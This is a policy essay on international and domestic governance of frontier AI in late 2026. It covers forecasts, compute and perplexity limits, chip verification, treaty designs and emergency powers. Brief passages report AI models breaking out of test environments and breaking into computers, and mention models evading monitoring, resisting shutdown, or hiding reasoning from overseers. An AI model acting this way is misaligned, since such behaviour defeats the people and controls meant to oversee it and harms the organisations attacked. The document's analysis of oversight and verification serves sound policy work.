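Forecast timelines for superintelligence shortened in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier put it at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

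The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 by rapidly improving itself.

The table takes the time that earlier responses needed and counts it from December 2026.

| Earlier response | Time taken | Counted from December 2026 | Before November 2027 (Cotra's extrapolation)? | Before 2030 (Patel)? | Before 2040 (Erdil's median)? |
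|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue law, from Lehman's failure | 18 days | December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First authorised vaccine, from the start of Operation Warp Speed | 7 months | July 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dodd–Frank, from Lehman's failure | 22 months | October 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol signed, from the ozone hole paper | 28 months | April 2029 | No | Yes | Yes |
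| First CFC limits in force, from the ozone hole paper | 50 months | February 2031 | No | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol signed, from the first warning | 13 years 3 months | March 2040 | No | No | No, by a few months |

If Cotra's extrapolation is right, governments have time only for measures that rely on existing powers or very fast legislation. Patel's forecast leaves enough time to sign a treaty as quickly as the Montreal Protocol was signed, but not for its first limits to take effect. Counting from the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 helps a little, because it moves the treaty to August 2028 and the limits to June 2030. Even a fairly slow response could work if the change comes on Erdil's median date, but Erdil also gives a 20% chance of a much earlier change, so a treaty signed in April 2029 might well come too late.

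Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions, so none of these dates is very reliable. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a government that waited until the end of 2028 to see whether Erdil's early scenario came true before acting would have about a year left if Patel's forecast is right, less than Congress took to pass Dodd–Frank.

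## Late 2026: who would have to comply, how it could be checked and what it would cost

The ozone treaty covered a small industry of about 15 manufacturers, and governments could measure its output in tonnes. Frontier AI also has few manufacturers, but it is an enormous industry and there is no agreed unit for measuring its output.

### A short list of companies

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest public models in December 2026. Meta and xAI also trained very large ones. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and a few others were some months behind and published many of their best models with open weights. A treaty covering everyone near the frontier would start with about ten companies, though the number depends on how far behind a company can be and still count.

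Even fewer firms control the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced chip-printing machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. A few governments could therefore count most new advanced chips as they left the factory, much as they count CFCs under the ozone treaty. Huawei's chips are the main exception, and counting them would require China's cooperation.

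Many people in the industry want limits. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the companies' own safety commitments should become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. CFC producers asked for less in 1986, when they sought only slower growth. But the AI companies want restraint across the whole field because they do not think they can safely slow down alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

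### What makes the list longer

American rules do not bind Chinese developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

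A developer can also rent chips instead of buying them, as Chinese companies did abroad before the American chip rule of November 2026. Regulators therefore need to know who rents the chips as well as who owns them.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments cannot recall the copies by treaty, and adapting the model takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it. A new limit on training would affect only later models.

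A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called *distillation*, and it costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. Pachocki says OpenAI hides its models' written reasoning from users partly to prevent distillation.

Training is also becoming more efficient. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks outsiders overestimated the company's training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

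### Counting training compute

Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and California's law all use training compute to decide which models to cover. Developers can estimate it before training begins. For most language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

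Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is below a threshold of 10²⁶. With twice as much text it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and be above the threshold.

An inspector can check the developer's figure against its hardware. An Nvidia H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in a long training run, so 10²⁶ FLOP would take 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 8,000 would cost about $250 million. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a state, and most of the Claude models of 2026 needed less.

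McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might not cover some capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. Anthropic accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. The company expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than most competitors' models, which makes its advice more credible.

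Lowering the threshold only helps for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the same drop will take two years. The formula also leaves out the later training in which a model practises tasks, so regulators have to add that separately. It doesn't count the computing a finished model spends on a hard question either, which can also make the model more capable.

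### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November, OpenAI proposed measuring what a model has learned rather than the amount of computing used to train it. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens behavior that scores well. OpenAI's measure, *perplexity*, describes only the result of pretraining.

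Testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token before that token appeared. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N), where pₙ is the probability of the last token.

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is also lower for better models.

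On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's own models and proposed that developers use loss to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The essay did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

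Developers need to choose such a limit soon if they want it to bind. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, the company would reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the earlier rate.

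Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

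| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains the other two drawbacks. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

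Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Across 19 open-weight models from January 2025 to July 2026, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow it less, since companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

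Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how such a limit could be gamed. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, in which companies keep discovering better algorithms during a slowdown without using them. A company that broke the rules, or a thief, could then catch up very quickly. They still favour the limit because it would gain some time and developers could correct it later.

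That seems right if the limit is one measure among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity scores also vary with the test text and the way a model divides words into tokens, so companies' published figures are not comparable. A shared test set would solve much of this problem. Kaplan wants developers to track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve as much attention as the usual performance scores. These measures are more directly related to the danger but harder to define. Neither compute nor perplexity has an agreed link to harm, whereas a tonne of each CFC did.

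### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

All these measures depend on honest reports from developers unless outsiders can inspect the computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check, using security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. It warned that many of the devices had not yet been built or properly tested. The three most common proposals would work roughly as follows.

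| Method | What outsiders would learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where each advanced chip is and who owns it, from reports by manufacturers and owners | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips, power use and work records at a site match its owner's declaration | Sites that nobody has declared, and forbidden training that looks like permitted work |
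| On-chip reporting | What kind of work a chip has done or where it is, from a tamper-resistant record | Older chips without the feature, and successful tampering |

Inspectors would first have to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Better on-chip features would later let owners use their chips more freely with fewer inspections.

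Power consumption reveals only the larger sites. By Berg and Ho's figures, an H100 running at full load with its supporting equipment draws about 1.26 kilowatts. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 of these chips, which would draw up to 37 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period needs only 290 chips and the power of about 300 homes, and could be hidden in an ordinary warehouse. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but governments would then have to find much smaller projects.

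### Two designs for a treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a slower and more open path to superintelligence. The project offers it mainly as a recommendation, not a forecast.

| | MIRI researchers' agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The United States and China lead a coalition that tries to bring in every country | The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and companies in several countries take part |
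| What is counted | Training compute: none above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval and monitoring from 10²² | Computing clusters large enough to use the published research |
| What happens to research | Bans on work that advances towards superintelligence or weakens the monitoring | All AI research becomes public |
| How cheating is found | Chip tracking, inspections, spying, power data and whistleblowers | Open research and monitoring of the large clusters |
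| Result | No superintelligence until it is safe to build | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

Scher and colleagues would also ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the rate used above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a legal private cluster could hardly break the main ban. However, it could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, and a developer might do this without asking for approval.

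The designs differ most in how they treat research on algorithms. Under the MIRI researchers' agreement, a cheater with hidden chips would have to make its own discoveries, but governments would need to police what scientists study, which is harder than counting chips. Under Plan A, governments don't have to police research and every country can see what the others know, but a cheater can read the research too, so it only needs the chips. Plan A also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on the nuclear doctrine, which implies that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal failed.

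McCandlish's disclosure therefore seems more damaging to Plan A. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous when combined with published algorithms. A commenter replies that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. The MIRI researchers' limit is 100 times lower and would still forbid nearly all frontier models. It is also below the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, so it would prohibit training that many companies can already afford.

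Either treaty might fail over the order of concessions, as the Baruch Plan did. American companies would give up their lead early, by halting their training or publishing their research. In return, China would open its data centres and chip factories, and the United States would have to trust that China had declared all of them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede the American technological lead and might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Plan A, whose first deal comes in 2029, may be too late if superintelligence arrives as early as some forecasters now expect.

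### The cost of holding back

The EPA estimates that the original cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals cost the United States about $65 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, or about $62 billion a month. Google and Meta could survive without new frontier models, as DuPont could without CFCs, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides frontier models.

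A limit on training would not waste all of this investment, because data centres could keep running existing models, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues deliberately leaves current applications alone. But investors are also paying for models that do not exist yet, so a long halt would probably make AI companies worth much less. If Tooze is right that stopping the AI boom might crash the stock market, the losses could extend to people who own no AI shares directly.

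Society would also go without the benefits of better models during the halt, which OpenAI says include faster scientific discovery, new treatments and stronger cyber defences. Pachocki thinks the need for defences against other people's AI is the best reason to continue quickly, but not an excuse for recklessness. Refrigerator owners gave up very little by comparison, because the replacement chemicals worked just as well.

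Whether a halt is worth its cost depends on the size of the danger. A one-year halt that cost the United States 1% of its GDP, or about $305 billion, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster costing ten years of output by more than 0.1 percentage points. Scher and colleagues report that many people put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and on that view the halt is well worth its cost even if it removes only a hundredth of the risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a million would reject the halt. Disagreements about the risk from AI are therefore large enough to change whether a halt is worthwhile, unlike disagreements about ozone.

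### Could safer AI be a substitute?

AI companies might benefit from safer AI as DuPont did from the new refrigerants, if customers preferred it and the existing companies could make it. There is some evidence that they could. Pachocki points out that training models on human feedback was central to the first AI assistants, so research on making models behave better has already helped to create a product. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 and, by Pachocki's account, significantly better aligned. Companies also have good reasons to avoid an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers.

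But a substitute has to do the same job as the original without being as dangerous, and much of AI's danger comes from the abilities customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software or working for days without supervision. A weaker model is safer in some ways, but customers may not accept it while a rival sells a stronger one. Customers also can't easily tell whether a model is safe, whereas a chemist can test whether a gas contains chlorine. Pachocki warns that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning, one of its main ways of monitoring them.

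During a pause, existing models would probably be the nearest thing to a substitute for the next generation. They already do a lot of useful work, and better tools and cheaper computing could make them more useful without making them much more capable. This would reduce the cost of a pause, although the companies would still give up the larger profits they expect from new models.

### Would a country gain by stopping alone?

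Barrett's analysis of the ozone treaty showed that a country could gain from cutting its own CFCs whatever others did. The nearest equivalent in AI is a rule against defects that would harm a country's own people. The break-ins of 2026 damaged real organisations, so the United States has a reason to require safer tests and better protection of model weights even if China does neither. China likewise regulates its public chatbots for domestic political reasons.

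If the United States stopped developing more capable models for two years and Scher and colleagues' estimate is right, a Chinese company would catch up after about six months and could then go further. The United States would bear the whole cost of the remaining 18 months, but for most of that time the halt would not be delaying the first superintelligence. It would also lose its lead, which many American officials regard as a danger in itself. A short pause may still be worthwhile if safety researchers can use the time well.

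The companies have a similar problem but can manage short delays. In late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improving AI, according to Faisal. Amodei has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. A company might accept a delay of days or weeks on its own, but one that waited years would probably lose its customers and staff to a rival.

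### Is AI easier to police than it looks?

There is a good case that compliance with the treaty can be checked. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of expensive chips, and only a few factories can make them. A country that cheated would have to hide the chips, their power supply and a team of skilled researchers. Any of those researchers might talk, and the 1,200 signatures on the petition suggest that some would want to. The United States and China already spy on each other. Inspectors do not need to catch every small violation, as long as cheating is slow and risky enough that both governments prefer the treaty. The ozone treaty, for example, survived several years of illegal CFC-11 production in China.

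However, that gas spread through the air to other countries, where scientists could measure it, whereas a training run leaves little trace outside its building except heat and electricity use. Cheating on the ozone treaty could also go on for years without disaster, because the damage built up slowly. If a single secret model could escape control or give its owner a decisive military advantage, an AI treaty might fail the first time inspectors missed a violation. Companies have also sold millions of advanced chips without a register, so inspectors would start with an incomplete list.

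The optimists are probably right about the largest training runs over the next few years, if the United States and China both want an agreement. Their case is weaker for a ban that must last decades, because better algorithms keep reducing the size of the project that inspectors have to find. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread too widely for anyone to monitor.

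## Late 2026: legal powers and plans for an AI emergency

Officials have often moved fastest when they could rely on existing laws, as they did for the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG in 2008 and the directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in 2026. The best-known American emergency power over industry is the Defense Production Act, which Presidents Trump and Biden both used during the Covid-19 pandemic.

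### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It originally had seven sets of powers. Four of them, including the powers to seize property and to cap wages and prices, expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain:

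- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders.
- Title III lets the president expand the supply of critical goods with loans, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII contains the definitions and several other powers, such as approving voluntary agreements between companies.

During the pandemic, officials used Title I to give vaccine contracts priority and Title III to pay manufacturers of medical supplies. Congress gave the programme another $10 billion in 2021.

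Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a part of Title VII that lets the government collect information from industry. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule requiring regular reports. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives doubted that a law about defence production could justify it. The department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order.

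Most of the act's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. They were due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) added ten weeks as part of a stopgap funding law. The law took effect on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, but it let the powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During another lapse, the president could not use these powers to respond to an AI emergency.

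A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the act to 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only in a declared emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not do so. The main evidence is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on facts that neither side disputed.

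In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the two restrictions.

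Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a law on military purchasing.

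In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "we are very close here." A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the case, so the limits of these powers remain unsettled.

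The dispute is an awkward precedent for people who want the government to have strong emergency powers over AI, because Hegseth threatened to use such a power to remove a developer's safeguards.

### Why a power to compel production is a poor brake

The Defense Production Act helps a government get more of the goods it needs. Even the 1942 ban on civilian car production served to free factories and metal for weapons. A government worried about a dangerous AI model wants to restrict it, and may have no use for the chips this would free.

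The government could try to use Title I indirectly, by ordering so much computing time that little remained for training, but it would have to pay for all the time it ordered. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and a model can be dangerous without any material being scarce. It is unclear whether Title I could force a company to make a different product, such as a version of Claude without restrictions, rather than deliver its existing one sooner.

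The other titles are more useful. Title III could pay for cyber defences or for chips with built-in monitoring. The government can also approve voluntary agreements, which give companies a defence against competition law when they cooperate under an approved plan. This power does not expire in December, and in 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate the distribution of medical supplies. AI companies that say they cannot slow down alone might use such an agreement to slow down together. But no company would have to join, and the president would have to accept that slowing down served national defence. Trump has argued that the country must stay ahead of China.

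### Powers to withdraw a model

European regulators can already order a company to withdraw a model from their market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public service. The EU's voluntary code for developers sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, developers should also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, which gives officials time to plan.

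Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities if an event threatens serious damage and existing laws are inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The wording seems broad enough to cover an AI model, but nobody has tested it. In the pandemic, the government passed a new law instead of using the Act.

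| Power | What it could do about a dangerous model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Obtain information, pay for defences, approve joint action by companies | Poorly suited to a ban, and mostly expires on 11 December |
| US export controls | Bar foreigners from using it | Designed for foreign access, not for dangers at home |
| EU AI Act | Order its restriction or withdrawal | Applies to the European market |
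| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Prohibit activities temporarily | 30 days at a time, untested on AI |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Suspend a public service | Apply inside China and mainly target content |

### China's emergency system

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible national emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the country's general emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a standards committee issued guidance applying the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

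Most existing measures deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. To cover catastrophes, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to act if its model crosses a danger threshold. A developer might promise to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that exceeds a set score until it has better safeguards. The tests would belong to the monitoring phase and the promises to the prevention phase. Regulators would not need to invent a new system, and the EU's code and Californian law already take the same approach.

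The proposal depends heavily on developers being honest about their tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to copy themselves and attack computers, but it has not published the results. A monitoring phase is also of little use if people are afraid to report bad news. China's existing emergency system did not guarantee an early warning about Covid-19. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness.

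### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House compared earlier crises and found that governments mostly rely on existing institutions. It wants governments to draft AI agreements before they need them, and cites the ozone treaty as an example. An American-led draft for reducing HFCs was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so they could move quickly once they agreed politically.

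According to Chatham House, a useful draft is one whose scope, main duties and general approach to enforcement governments have already settled. It consists of separate parts that they can combine to suit the crisis, and it uses existing enforcement bodies. Governments should also agree on "red lines", such as AI that helps to design biological weapons, and set up private channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

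At home, each government would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions. Officials could then, under court supervision, demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations. Companies would build in "circuit breakers", which block certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut a system down.

The Kigali example is a weaker precedent for AI than it appears, because the HFC draft amended a treaty that already had a fund, regular reporting and decades of trust, and AI has no such treaty. Chatham House also suggests postponing the hardest questions about enforcement and cost-sharing until governments approve the final text. Negotiators did the same with the Pandemic Agreement, which is still not open for signature. A draft would save negotiators time on the wording, but probably much less on the bargaining.

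### Capacity without new emergency powers

Winter and Bullock published *Radical Optionality* on 20 April 2026, 13 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form the transformation will take, and that governments will need to supervise it. Since building the necessary institutions takes years, governments have to begin before the need is certain.

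They want governments to do the following now:

- require developers to publish safety information, send sensitive details to officials and eventually accept outside audits;
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even when no one has broken a law;
- expand government testing of models and share the results with allies;
- help companies protect their models from theft;
- hire more experts, including a reserve who could advise in an emergency;
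- let regulators update the definition of a frontier model without a new law;
- leave state AI laws in place until there is a federal policy to replace them.

Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of success would justify the money. If the preparations cost $10 billion and had a 5% chance of being useful, they would need to save $200 billion when useful to break even. That is about 0.7% of one year's American GDP, and a serious AI disaster could easily cost more. The calculation supports spending a lot, but it doesn't show that money can buy the capacity quickly. AI companies can pay experts many times a government salary, and Winter and Bullock accept that higher pay alone won't solve the hiring problem.

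They deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers like the Defense Production Act, and give the Anthropic dispute as an example of why. A government might need to cut a company out of supply chains or force it to change a model in a real emergency, but an abusive government might do the same to a company it disliked. Skilled testers and good information help a government respond to an emergency and are less useful for punishing a company.

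However, testers who find a dangerous model still need somebody with the power to stop it. If emergency powers are left out, officials can still use force in a crisis, but they may do so under whatever law they can find, as they did with export controls in June 2026. That law may have fewer limits than one written for the purpose.

### Rehearsals

Exercises are an easy way to find out whether a plan works. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal AI exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a cyberattack involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. The exercises and guide were useful preparation for ordinary hacking, but less useful for models that break out of their test environments, as several did in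 2026.

A later exercise by the research organisation RAND came closer to that problem. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a wave of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI was responsible, and their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. In a real crisis, a government might retaliate against another country for something an AI had done. Players in an exercise risk nothing, though, so their choices are only weak evidence of what real officials would do.

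An exercise also achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. In 2019 the American health department simulated a flu pandemic that began in China, and found confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Both problems recurred a few months later with Covid-19.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a *ratchet*. A war or depression leads people to accept new government powers, and afterwards the government gives up only some of them. New agencies and the businesses they support defend the remaining powers, and the public gets used to them. On this view, a temporary power over AI could become a permanent way to control what may be the most important industry in the economy.

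The later history of the Defense Production Act gives this argument some support. The act began as a way to supply soldiers in Korea, but Congress later widened its definition of national defence and added energy to the materials it covers (testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, 2025). In October 2026 the administration used money from the act for a gas pipeline and power lines, and announced that it would use the act to expand an oil refinery. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the pipeline and power-line announcements featured Republican congressmen facing contested elections.

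But governments do not always keep the emergency powers they gain. Congress let the act's harshest powers expire within three years, and after 2008 it narrowed the Federal Reserve's power to lend in emergencies. The next president revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office. These cases don't refute Higgs, who was describing the overall growth of government, but they suggest that a power's design affects how long it lasts. The British 30-day limit makes ministers justify their regulations again every month, whereas Congress has usually renewed the American act for years at a time. A narrow power that expires quickly and that a court can review seems safer than a broad permanent one or none at all.

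### Plans for the wrong crisis

Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's plans assumed influenza and focused mostly on coping with the spread of a disease rather than stopping it. A government could make the same mistake with AI by preparing for a cyberattack and then facing a biological weapon or a model that resists being shut down.

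Chatham House proposes writing plans in separate parts, while Winter and Bullock propose investing in people and information that would help in any crisis. In 2008, the Treasury quickly switched from the first option in the "Break the Glass" memo to another, which supports both proposals.

Automatic triggers are harder to defend because they require defining the crisis in advance. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. Such a trigger could reasonably start an inspection or a short delay, but should not impose a long ban by itself.

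### What waiting could cost

People who want strict limits now can use Winter and Bullock's own argument against them. If institutions take years to build, so do treaties and inspection systems. A government that only prepares may lose its chance to act cheaply, as governments did with CFCs in the 1970s.

Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home recording that personal computers soon made mostly irrelevant. They also think that a treaty against frontier AI or a halt to data-centre construction has no realistic chance in the near future, and that even people who want either should therefore support preparation in the meantime.

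This is a good reason to prepare, but it does not justify delaying every measure. A government can later relax a limit that proves unnecessary, but it cannot recall a published model, and it would struggle to find millions of chips that companies had sold without a register. Anyone who wants to keep options open should therefore support a few early measures, such as registering advanced chips as they leave the factory and testing the most capable models before their developers publish the weights. These would cost companies something now, but much less than a halt in training.
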